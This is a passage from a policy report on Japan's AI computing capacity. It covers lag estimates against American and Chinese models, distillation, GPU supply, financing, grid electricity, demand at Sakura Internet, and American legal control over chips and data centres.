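American firms now spend more than half of their computing on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. This share is presumably of training computing only, because serving customers takes up about half of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI's estimate for o1 assumed that the stages after pretraining used relatively little computing, so estimates made the same way are probably too low for newer models.

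The extra spending seems to have improved the models. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The prediction loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5.

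Serving customers uses the same chips as training. If Noetra's models became popular, the GPUs answering requests from factories would be unavailable for training the next model.

### Reaching the same ability with less computing

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with less computing, through better model designs, cleaner data and improved training methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress this way.

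Algorithmic progress probably helps followers more than leaders, because a follower knows that the goal is reachable and roughly how to reach it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, tries to measure this effect. It groups models by ability and calculates how fast the computing needed to train a model at each level has fallen. The weighted average is about a 60-fold fall per year, and the median is 16-fold. The paper forecasts a fall of roughly 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

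The estimates vary too widely to settle much. In a comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader argues that estimates based on benchmark scores are too high, but that the more usual figure of 3 times a year is too low for catching up. If the computing needed to match a model fell 20-fold in a year, a developer could have matched GPT-5 a year later with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 15 days on ABCI 3.0. At 3 times a year, it would take 102 days. Either is possible on ABCI 3.0, which Japan already has.

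Chinese developers have built competitive models with much less computing. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 150 for GPT-5, with about a sixteenth of the training computing and three months later. The Japanese supercomputer CHIE-4 could do Kimi K2 Thinking's final training run in two weeks.

There are many estimates of how far such models trail the best American ones, and most fall between three and seven months:

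- Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. 
- Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap at 4.4 months in September, using the length of task that a model can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models.
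- Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for Chinese open-weight models, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max reshape the global*.
- DeepSeek itself put its V4 model three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

The gap between Chinese and American models may be growing again. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that it could reach nine months, because the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers had made their models harder to copy. On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though recent changes to the index had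 lowered the Chinese scores slightly.

Dating models by their public release also understates how far the follower is behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

These Chinese companies are short of computing only by American standards. A laboratory with a sixteenth of OpenAI's capacity in December 2025 would have had about 109,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times as many as all of Japan's domestic operators combined. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much on computing as Anthropic in 2025. They still had to run their own experiments, and could have avoided most of that spending if reading about other companies' discoveries were enough.

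Epoch AI also doubts that companies with less computing can make up for it by developing better methods. Testing a new method at scale takes many GPUs, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. Published ideas help everyone, including the leaders. The main way left for a poorer company to gain on the leaders is to learn from their models.

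### What distillation can and cannot do

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. DeepSeek produced 800,000 examples with its most powerful model and trained a small model on them. The small model's score on a well-known mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to the Hindustan Times.

It takes surprisingly little text. Developers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with around 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models, according to Epoch AI. But the smaller the student, the more it loses:

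| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The savings also depend on which ability is measured. On an easier mathematics test, the distilled models matched others that had used roughly hundreds of times more computing for pretraining, but on GPQA the saving was only severalfold. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing severalfold but doesn't close it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* also describes the benefits as very uneven, and largest for skills for which a developer has not yet built its own training process.

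Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, explains in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a start. The large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which needs its own GPUs. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's main AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reason was that distillation could help ByteDance keep closing the gap with Claude but hardly ever pass it.

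The supply of good answers to copy may also shrink. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect companies that collect answers in bulk. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers get by 90% to 99%, although the company expects distillers to find ways around them. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that the US Treasury secretary has threatened sanctions against Chinese firms that distil covertly on an industrial scale.

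A Japanese company that tried the same thing could lose access to the American models that its customers use. It can safely distil from its own larger models, as Preferred Networks does, or from open-weight models whose licences allow it. The open-weight models, however, are already some months behind.

### The 13-month estimate

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has estimated the effects of computing and distillation in months of American lead over China. According to ChinaTalk, the institute found that the leading American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much AI computing as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how abilities have grown with computing in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation lets the Chinese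 laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months. Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026), a secondary source, reports that the institute measured abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A simple calculation also gives about 13 months. If the largest runs grow 4.5 times a year and software makes each FLOP about three times as productive each year, effective computing grows 13.5-fold a year, so a 16-fold increase takes just under 13 months. Distillation recovers half of the lead, which equals a factor of four in computing because the scale is logarithmic. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

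The distillation half of the estimate is the weaker one because it rests on a few experiments with small models and a few benchmarks. The result fits the observed lag of six to seven months, but any other advantage of about six months would fit it too. Chinese companies can also buy training data and practice tasks more cheaply a few months after American laboratories have paid full price, and they pick up ideas from published work or leaks. For these reasons, ChinaTalk puts the total advantage of following the leaders at more than 6.5 months. According to the Hindustan Times, Saif Khan, an analyst in Washington, also thinks that the Chinese lag would almost double without distillation. His view makes the size of the effect plausible but doesn't show that distillation alone is responsible.

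Nobody seems to have applied the method to Japan. Thirteen months for a factor of 16 is 3.25 months per doubling. In December 2025 OpenAI used about 100 times as much computing as SoftBank had in its Japanese clusters, a gap of 6.6 doublings, or about 22 months. If distillation again recovered half of that, the lag would be 11 months. The National Institute of Informatics has trailed OpenAI by roughly two years on Japanese tests, which is close to the 22-month figure, but that may be a coincidence, because the institute's training runs were much smaller than SoftBank's clusters would allow.

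Noetra would not shorten this lag much. If OpenAI's computing grew 2.5-fold a year, far more slowly than in 2025, it would have about 94 times as much computing as Noetra in June 2028. The method again gives a lag of about 21 months, before accounting for distillation.

The estimate for Japan applies the method to a gap well beyond the factor of 16 for which the institute used it. It also assumes that both sides' computing grows at the same pace, but Japan's largest cluster has not grown since July 2025. A follower whose computing does not grow has to rely entirely on better software. Closing a hundredfold gap that way would take about 18 months if software cut the computing needed by a factor of 20 each year, and more than four years if it cut it by a factor of 3.

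### Faster progress in the best-equipped laboratories

All these lags assume that the leaders keep improving at about their past speed, but in 2026 they seem to have sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study from the evaluation organisation METR, drew trend lines through the losses that OpenAI published. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. The scaling law predicts instead that, with steady growth in computing, each year's improvement will be smaller than the last.

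According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast this year as before. It estimated that the growing use of AI in research and development could explain about 80% of the increase.

Others see a one-time catch-up. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. In gw's account, the company solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then ran several larger training runs on GPUs it already had. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* makes a similar case for Anthropic. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's speedup may simply have come later because the company adopted large-scale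 reinforcement learning later.

The catch-up explanation fits the nearly flat losses before 2026 well, because any recovery looks dramatic next to an unusually slow period. Part of the jump could also come from the test itself. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's test set is small and reports a worry that the graph's shape is an artefact, though he doubts that it is. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly again once the company has used up its backlog, perhaps during 2027.

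The cause matters less for Japan than one might expect, because either way the gains went to companies with a great deal of computing. A backlog of ideas helps only a developer that can afford the larger runs. AI systems that do research also need GPUs to run on, and Epoch AI warns that companies that can run more copies of the best models could pull further ahead even if the ratio of computing stayed the same. A Japanese laboratory can rent released American models to help with its research, but not the models that developers keep for internal use.

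### What Japanese developers could train

A Japanese team could train a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking with existing machines. If final runs took up the same share of the team's computing as at MiniMax, CHIE-4 could do the whole project, including experiments, in about two months. Computing capacity therefore hasn't kept Japan from producing a model as good as the best Chinese ones of late 2025. More likely reasons are a lack of people who have built such a model before and limited access to CHIE-4.

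Using other developers' open-weight models is even easier. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses 64 or more GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. Several Japanese operators have that many GPUs, but a hospital or a machine shop does not. In Mozilla's comparison, models that fit on one server score 10 points lower than the best open model, and models that fit on one GPU score 23 points lower.

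Japan's present machines can't support frontier research into new methods, or reinforcement learning at the scale American laboratories now use. In 2028, Noetra's system could train a model the size of today's largest, but if the frontier keeps advancing at its current pace, that model would be one to two years behind the frontier when finished. It might be good enough for translation, office work and many uses in factories, but it would not satisfy the ruling party's subcommittee, which wants a Japanese model to match the world's best.

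None of the lag estimates cover robots. They are based on tests of language, mathematics, coding and science, so they can't show whether a model trained on Japanese factory data needs more computing or less to be competitive.

Better data on developers that trail the frontier would settle much of the uncertainty about how much computing a competitive model needs. The most useful data would be how many months a developer takes to match an earlier frontier model, all the computing it used (including experiments and reinforcement learning), and the amount of its training data that came from stronger models. No published estimate of the lag includes all of these for a single developer.

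Pachocki wants developers to compare their losses. Doing so on a shared set of test data would show how far a new Japanese model had progressed before reinforcement learning. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Losses are also hard to compare between companies because their models split text into tokens differently. The comparison would therefore need tests of finished models as well as losses, and for Noetra these tests should include robot tasks.

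METI could require such figures from Noetra, starting with the company's first model.

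## Whether chips, money, electricity or demand limits Japan

Japan has far fewer GPUs than the size of its economy would suggest, and the remedy depends on the reason. Subsidies help if operators are short of money. They do little if the grid can't supply a new site, and they are wasted if nobody rents the GPUs. Much of the evidence comes from Sakura Internet, which publishes detailed figures on its GPU business. Since 2023 it has waited for chips, lost money on GPUs it couldn't rent out, and then found customers for nearly all of them.

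### Chips

In October 2024 the Japan Fair Trade Commission wrote that one manufacturer, plainly Nvidia, had about 80% of the world's GPU market. Supply fell short of demand, and companies were competing hard for the chips. The commission then collected 712 comments and interviewed about 50 companies and other interested parties. By June 2025 it had concluded that greater supply had eased the earlier shortage, according to Japan's note in the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). Some companies still had trouble getting chips, but nobody reported a specific attempt to restrict access.

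Purchases by Sakura Internet and GMO Internet Group give a rough idea of the waiting times. The dates come from company notices, such as Sakura Internet's *GPU クラウドサービスへの追加投資に関するお知らせ* (2023), and from Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2026), which summarizes a GMO filing.

| Decision to buy | Purchase | Delivery or first use | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Sakura, ¥3.2 billion of H100 servers | September and December 2023 (planned delivery) | 3 to 6 months |
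| August 2023 | Sakura, ¥7.85 billion of H100 servers | April 2024 (planned delivery) | 8 months |
| April 2024 | Sakura, B200s | August 2025 (first use) | 16 months |
| October 2024 | Sakura, 1,072 H200s | June 2025 (first use) | 8 months |
| April 2026 | GMO, up to 42 B300 servers | from August 2026 (planned delivery) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Sakura, ¥26 billion of Rubin servers | January 2027 (planned delivery) | 6 months |

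Sakura Internet explained in a 2024 notice that it bought the H200s to meet demand because the B200 was late. Apart from that delay, these mid-sized companies got their chips, or expect to get them, within about eight months. Sakura Internet should receive Rubin chips soon after volume production starts.

Sakura Internet, which was still undecided in April, announced the Rubin order in its *Notice Regarding Investment in Infrastructure for Generative AI Services* (2026). The ¥26 billion investment also has to cover networking and storage, so if the servers cost about as much per GPU as Rubin racks, it would buy at most 1,700 to 2,400 GPUs, or 11,000 to 16,000 H100-equivalents. The order will still probably more than double the company's capacity.

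Chips therefore don't seem to limit Japanese companies that want a few hundred or a couple of thousand GPUs. Much larger orders may be harder to fill. When the commission reported, no Japanese operator had installed even half of the 27,500 GPUs that Noetra now wants, and Noetra competes with American companies that order hundreds of thousands at a time.

The shortage now affects smaller buyers mainly through higher prices. Memory prices more than tripled in the year to February 2026, according to Apricitas (2026), an economics newsletter. GMO's B300 servers cost about ¥20 million per GPU, assuming eight GPUs in each, while Sakura Internet paid about ¥12 million for each of its last B200s. The two prices aren't strictly comparable because the B300 has more memory.

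### Money

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Understanding AI (2026), a newsletter. At 160 yen to the dollar, the quarter's total was about ¥37 trillion, or ¥400 billion a day, which is about the same as FRONTia's first-year budget. Sakura Internet spent ¥36.8 billion on capital projects in the whole year to March 2026.

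Japan's large technology companies are also small by this standard. NTT Data had sales of ¥2.6 trillion and an operating profit of ¥144 billion in the six months to September, according to クラウド Watch's *NTTデータグループ、2026年度上期連結決算は増収減益も、DC譲渡益の反動除く実質ベースでは営業増益を維持* (2026). The five American companies spend more than NTT Data's half-year sales on capital projects every week.

A seventh of the quarter's total, to allow for Japan's smaller economy, would still be ¥5.3 trillion, about eight times what all buyers in Japan spent on AI servers and storage in 2025. According to TechRadar, the Japanese government is seeking ¥32.7 trillion of public and private investment by 2035 in a programme that includes cloud computing and data centres, which is less than the five American companies spent in three months.

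Sakura Internet's finances are stretched even though the state pays half of its GPU investment. In the year to March 2026 its business brought in ¥6.2 billion of cash and it invested ¥24.6 billion, so its cash fell by almost half to ¥15.4 billion. The Rubin servers, which it will buy mainly with bank loans, cost about as much as its net worth of ¥30.3 billion. A second order of that size soon afterwards would probably require money from new shareholders or another subsidy.

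The weak yen makes GPUs more expensive in Japan because their prices are tied to the dollar. A $100,000 GPU costs ¥16 million at 160 yen to the dollar and would cost ¥12 million at 120. The difference hurts a company with thin profits, but it explains very little of a 100-to-1 gap.

Japan also has a new tax break for investment in equipment and buildings. Companies can write off the whole cost at once or take a tax credit of up to 7%, according to METI. A project must cost at least ¥3.5 billion (¥500 million for smaller firms) and have an expected return of at least 15%. The tax break is worth little to a company that pays little tax, and Sakura Internet's ordinary profit last year was ¥105 million.

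Japan has companies that can raise very large sums for data centres. SoftBank Group is developing its Ohio site on the basis of a 20-year lease with OpenAI, and its Texas site has a 15-year contract. Nvidia will back OpenAI's lease payments for at least 4.25 of the Ohio site's 8 gigawatts, according to Mynavi News. In the same quarter, SoftBank Group lost ¥597 billion by changing its plans for buying power equipment in the United States, a loss 1.5 times the size of FRONTia's first-year budget.

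Lenders in the United States also want a customer in place before they lend. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs, borrows against individual customer contracts, and each loan can cover 70% to 100% of the cost of the equipment for that contract. It has about $133 billion of unfilled orders, according to Toyo Keizai's *エヌビディアも出資するAIクラウドのコアウィーブが｢無担保社債に頼らない資金計画｣を提示 売上高は2.7倍に急成長* (2026). In Japan, Sakura Internet's best-known contract runs for about two years. Much of Japan's apparent shortage of money is probably a shortage of customers willing to sign for 15 or 20 years.

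American funding is limited too. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in, according to Understanding AI, and AI companies have sold or priced more than $300 billion of shares in 2026. If investors lost confidence, American construction would slow and GPUs might become cheaper for Japanese buyers.

### Electricity

According to TechRadar, data centres use about 1.7 gigawatts of electricity in Japan and 29.2 in the United States, a ratio of 1 to 17. The GPUs of Japan's domestic operators need only about 55 megawatts, including cooling, or around 3% of the Japanese data centre total. So a general shortage of electricity can't be the reason these operators have so few GPUs. In April Sakura Internet said that its data centre in Ishikari, on the northern island of Hokkaido, had room for more GPUs.

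Electricity prices matter less than chip prices. A B200 uses about 2.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. If electricity cost ¥25 per kilowatt-hour, powering the GPU would cost about ¥57 an hour, while its purchase price spread over four years comes to about ¥340 an hour. Halving the electricity price would cut the combined cost by 7%. Sakura Internet expected to pay about ¥1 billion more for electricity this financial year, ¥600 million of it because of higher prices. In July it found that electricity was costing less than planned.

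Electricity is more of a constraint for new large sites, especially around Tokyo. TEPCO Power Grid, which runs the area's network, had applications for 15 gigawatts of new connections at the end of March 2026, 20% more than a year earlier, according to Shulman Advisory's *Japan Data Center Update 17* (2026). TEPCO Power Grid's slides give the size of a typical application as about 130 megawatts, close to that of Noetra's planned site. The company supplied data centers with 0.36 gigawatts in 2024 and plans to supply 5 gigawatts in 2030 and 9.5 from 2037.

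TEPCO Power Grid publishes a map of substations with at least 50 megawatts of spare capacity, where it can connect large customers soonest. Even there, it estimates that construction would take about five or ten years, not including the time needed to acquire land.

Japan connects customers to the grid in the order they apply, and some stall or change their plans while holding their place, according to a Mitsubishi Research Institute study for METI. In June 2026 TEPCO Power Grid applied to change its rules from October so that it could cancel an application if the customer altered it before signing or took more than three months to pay for the works. If many applicants are speculative, the 15 gigawatts will shrink.

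The queue in Texas is far longer:

| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre electricity use | 1.7 GW | 29.2 GW |
| Large customers waiting | 15 GW (Tokyo area) | 226 GW (Texas) |
| Queue compared with the area's peak demand | about a quarter | about 2.6 times |

The Texas queue was 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024, and data centres make up about 77% of it today, according to Clean Power Press (2026). The state added only about 23 gigawatts of new generation in 2024 and 2025 together. American developers also face more opposition from voters. In November Democrats won both houses of Congress in an election in which many candidates campaigned against data centres, and voters in Georgia will decide in a referendum whether a $17 billion project goes ahead. By contrast, the Japanese city of Utsunomiya is holding a public tender to choose a developer for a data centre beside a substation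 that can supply up to 400 megawatts, though work there will not start until 2029.

American companies have kept building quickly despite these queues, so slow grid connections don't have to stop a builder with enough money. Companies in Japan are also finding ways around the wait. KDDI, for example, avoided it near Osaka by reusing a factory's power supply.

JERA plans to put its 400-megawatt data centre next to one of its power plants in Chiba, near Tokyo. Its British partner, the developer RHAELM, promises power years earlier than a normal grid connection could, according to Exame's *O plano de US$ 140 bilhões do Japão para data centers* (2026). The site should open in stages from 2028 and reach full capacity in 2029, but so far the partners have signed only a memorandum.

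Another way is to build far from Tokyo, in places with spare electricity, which works well for training runs. Highreso opened a GPU data centre in Genkai, on the southern island of Kyushu, in August 2025, and SoftBank chose Hokkaido for its Tomakomai campus. METI publishes a map of areas where data centres can get power early and plans to build power lines ahead of demand in selected regions. Customers still prefer sites near the capital, and Greater Tokyo has about 70% of Japan's data centre demand, according to Freedom Bunker's *Days After Trump’s “Tremendous Tax” Threat, Anthropic And Meta Are Talking Data* (2026), which relays a Nikkei report.

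Forecasts of data centres' electricity demand differ widely. In 2025 the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected Japan's data centres to need 6.6 to 7.7 gigawatts at peak by 2034 and thought immediate shortages were unlikely, according to RCR Wireless' *Data center boom in to triple power demand in Japan by 2034* (2025). On 2 December 2026 the government said it expected AI data centres alone to need more than 10 gigawatts within five years, according to The Business Times' *Japan to steer data centres to power-rich sites to meet rising demand*. If Tokyo's share stayed at 70%, it would need 7 gigawatts, about 2 gigawatts more than TEPCO Power Grid plans to supply in 2030.

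The government intends to direct data centres to priority areas, shorten environmental assessments for some power plants, and seek up to 55 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity over seven years. Wood Mackenzie found that new gas plants often take seven to ten years to build, so few of them will supply power before the early 2030s.

If Japan builds more gas power, it will also have to import more fuel. Running 10 gigawatts around the clock on gas would take roughly 10 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas a year, assuming a modern plant generates about 9 megawatt-hours per tonne. JERA trades about 35 million tonnes a year. Japan would then depend on foreign gas as well as foreign chips, though it could at least buy the gas from several countries.

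### Demand

Sakura Internet's quarterly sales of GPU services show how thin the Japanese market was in 2025:

| Quarter | GPU sales (billion yen) |
|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | 0.5 |
| July to September 2024 | 1.7 |
| October to December 2024 | 1.8 |
| January to March 2025 | 2.7 |
| April to June 2025 | 1.4 |
| July to September 2025 | 1.5 |
| October to December 2025 | 1.8 |
| January to March 2026 | 3.5 |

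Sakura Internet's GPU sales halved in the spring of 2025 because one large generative AI project ended. The company had expected the project to continue, and cut its forecast of GPU sales for the year from ¥15.8 billion to ¥8.5 billion (*Notice Regarding Revision of Earnings Forecast*, 2025). Competition was also pushing prices down. With an average of about 4,200 GPUs installed that year, sales came to roughly ¥220 per GPU per hour. Before subsidies and spread over four years, the GPUs cost about ¥7 billion a year, so actual sales of ¥8.1 billion left little for electricity, buildings and staff.

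Sakura Internet's recovery began in February 2026 with the contract for the newest B200s, which runs until March 2028. A national institution followed in April with a contract worth about ¥3.8 billion, and the National Institute of Informatics in May with one worth about ¥2.5 billion, according to Toyo Keizai's *〈1年で需給一変の深層〉"GPU余剰で赤字転落"から一転･･･｢さくらインターネット急回復｣が映す国産クラウドの現在地* (2026). In July the company's president, Kunihiro Tanaka, wrote that all its GPUs were in use. The company forecasts GPU sales of ¥18.4 billion this year, or about ¥390 per GPU per hour.

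SAKURA Internet's total sales rose only from ¥11.1 billion in April–June to ¥11.7 billion in July–September, the latter figure according to finanzen.at's *SAKURA Internet vermeldete Zahlen zum jüngsten Quartal* (2026). One would expect this of a company with no free GPUs until the new ones arrive.

The evidence for strong private demand is weaker than the word "full" suggests. The two public contracts are worth about a third of this year's forecast GPU sales, and both end in March 2027. The state is therefore providing much of the demand as well as paying for part of the supply. Sakura Internet has about 5,400 GPUs, so its experience can't show whether customers would rent 50,000.

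Sellers expect demand to grow, but not at the American pace. SoftBank Corp., a telecoms company with an interest in a high forecast, expects its cloud and AI revenue to grow by 30% a year, after 31% growth in April to June (SoftBank Corp., 2026). The price of computing has been falling by about a fifth to a quarter each year, so 30% revenue growth would require 1.6 to 1.8 times as much computing each year. The world's stock of computing has been growing about 2.5 times a year.

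IDC (2026), which sells its forecasts to hardware and cloud companies, expects Japanese spending on inference servers to pass spending on training servers in 2027 and reach about 60% of the total by 2030. Inference demand would fill many small sites more easily than one very large cluster.

Many Japanese customers also choose American suppliers. The Fair Trade Commission found that the three largest cloud companies still had a high share of GPU cloud services in Japan. Japanese demand for computing could therefore be growing quickly while Japanese operators struggle to find customers.

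### Which limit comes first

Japanese cloud companies are probably limited at present by the number of customers willing to commit for several years. Chips arrive within months, power is available for sites of a few megawatts, and Sakura Internet's loan-financed order suggests that banks lend when contracts are in place. This conclusion is less secure than in 2025 because Sakura Internet's GPU capacity is now full. If it stays full after the public contracts end in March 2027, money will have become the tighter limit.

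One objection is that customers for very large clusters can't appear before the clusters do. American companies such as Google and Meta got around this problem by building for their own models and services and paying out of their profits. No Japanese company has profits on that scale, so the state now pays for Noetra's GPUs instead. Money is Noetra's tightest limit, since its expected cost has risen above the planned funding.

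Electricity would be the next limit, and it already limits sites of 100 megawatts or more around Tokyo. American companies that want to build in Japan have money, chips and customers, yet their largest projects won't open before 2028 or 2029. JERA mainly offers them speed. Japan's operators would face the same limit if they grew tenfold, because they would then need about 550 megawatts.

The remedy depends on the limit. More subsidies for buying GPUs would do little for a company that can't rent them out, while a government promise to rent a fixed number of GPUs for five years could help it borrow. Faster grid connections would mostly help American companies at first, because they are planning the largest sites. That would increase the computing capacity located in Japan but hardly change how much of it Japanese companies own.

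Better figures would show whether this order is right. METI could ask every cloud company it subsidises to report each month how many GPU-hours it sold, at what price, how many requests it turned away, and what share of the use public bodies paid for. Full machines, rising prices and long waiting lists would point to a shortage of money or chips. Half-empty machines would mean that Japan needs customers before more GPUs. For electricity, the useful figures are when each large applicant requested and received power, and how much of its reserved capacity it uses.

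## Who controls the computing and who can set rules for it

A Japanese company with enough money and electricity could still lose access to its AI systems because of a decision made abroad. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Three days later Japan's finance minister asked Washington for an explanation.

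Japan's exposure to such decisions depends on who runs the data centres in the country, who designs the chips and who owns the models. These facts also affect Japan's influence over AI rules, although a government can regulate products made and hosted elsewhere.

### Who operates the data centres

Richardson and colleagues found 775 data centre projects outside the United States by asking an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries in 2024 and checking the results by hand. The projects, some only planned, are in 123 countries and worth about $360 billion. They recorded the nationality of each project's operator, meaning the company that runs the site or sells cloud services from it.

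The American share is larger for AI than for data centres in general. American companies operated 27% of AI projects, which accounted for 56% of AI investment, while projects operated by companies from the host country accounted for only 19% of the investment. The researchers found no operator for about a quarter of the AI investment, so the true American share could be higher. They first classed a list of well-known companies as operators, then reviewed each case. The list includes Equinix, which mostly rents out space and power, so an order to Equinix would give Washington less control over the GPUs in a building than an order to Amazon.

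The study doesn't give operator shares for Japan. Its only figure for the country is that 18% of projects there had reported delays, cancellations or similar setbacks, compared with 12% in the whole dataset. If domestic operators have about 40,000 H100-equivalents and the mostly American hyperscalers have 50,000 to 75,000, American companies control 56% to 65% of the AI computing located in Japan, which is close to their share in the study.

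If a Tokyo hospital keeps patient records in an American company's data centre in Osaka, the records can fall under both countries' laws. Japan can inspect the building and apply its privacy law there. The United States can order the parent company to hand over the records under the CLOUD Act of 2018, which covers data that an American provider controls, wherever it is stored. If the two governments' orders conflict, the company has to break one country's law or persuade one government to give way.

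Richardson and colleagues add these claims together. The United States has 54% of the world's computing capacity on its soil, and its companies operate about 48% of the rest by value, so American authority could extend to about 76% of the total. With the newer customs data (72% in the United States and 18% outside both the United States and China) and the 56% figure for AI projects, the result is about 82%.

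Companies have noticed that governments will pay for independence. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the sale of "sovereign" clouds and AI factories with the oil concessions of the last century, in which foreign companies controlled land inside formally independent countries. The paper distinguishes between controlling what crosses a border and keeping outside powers from making decisions inside it. Microsoft's plan to offer SoftBank's GPUs through its Azure cloud would help Japan with the first but much less with the second.

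### Whose chips train the models

Japanese ownership of a data centre doesn't remove the dependence on American chips. Counterpoint Research's *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (2026) covers domestic language models in more than 80 countries outside the United States and China. Nvidia has a 92% share of the firm's index, according to *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research’s Sovereign AI LLM Index* (Einstein, 2026). *ソブリンAIにおけるNVIDIAの92％シェア分析と各国の独自LLM基盤整備に向けた選択肢* (林, 2026) gives the shares as 92.4% for Nvidia, 4.1% for AMD, 1.7% for Cerebras and 1.7% for everything else, across more than 170 models from 55 countries.

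林 describes these percentages as shares of the AI chips used for training, while Benzinga's *Nvidia’s Next AI Gold Rush Is Here* (2026) describes the 92% as a share of models. The second description fits the figures better. A total of 172 models, with 159 using Nvidia chips, seven AMD, three Cerebras and three something else, would give exactly the published percentages, and 林 names exactly three models in the last group. If the percentages count models, a small university model counts as much as a large commercial one, and the 92% is not Nvidia's share of the chips in these countries.

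Two of the three exceptions are Japanese. Fugaku-LLM, with 13 billion parameters, ran on the Fujitsu processors of the Fugaku supercomputer. The Tokyo start-up Sakana AI made EvoLLM-JP by combining existing open models. This took little computing, though other developers had already used computing to build those models. The third exception, the Israeli model Jamba 2, used Google's TPUs. AMD, Cerebras and Google are all American, so a country that avoids Nvidia usually ends up using chips from another American designer. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every AI project whose chips they could identify.

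### American controls on chips

Washington can restrict sales of Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because American export law also covers goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The broadest attempt to use this power was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, in its last week in office. It divided the world into three groups:

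- Companies from 18 allies, including Japan, could buy advanced AI chips for use at home without a licence.
- Most other countries had a ceiling of about 50,000 H100s' worth of chips up to 2027, unless they obtained special approval.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely shut out.

The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but allies were again exempt. It might still have affected Japan, because an American cloud company that wanted a general permit to build in the middle group of countries had to keep at least half of its AI computing in the United States. Japan would have competed with every other country for the rest.

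On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It argued that the rule burdened American companies and insulted the countries in the middle group. No single rule replaced it. The older controls on China stayed in force, and the Commerce Department issued warnings about smuggling and about Huawei's chips. The administration negotiated large sales to the Gulf states case by case, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete American AI systems to friendly countries.

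Japanese companies have continued to buy Nvidia's best chips. Since May 2025 they have been able to do so because no restriction applies to Japan, but no published rule promises them access.

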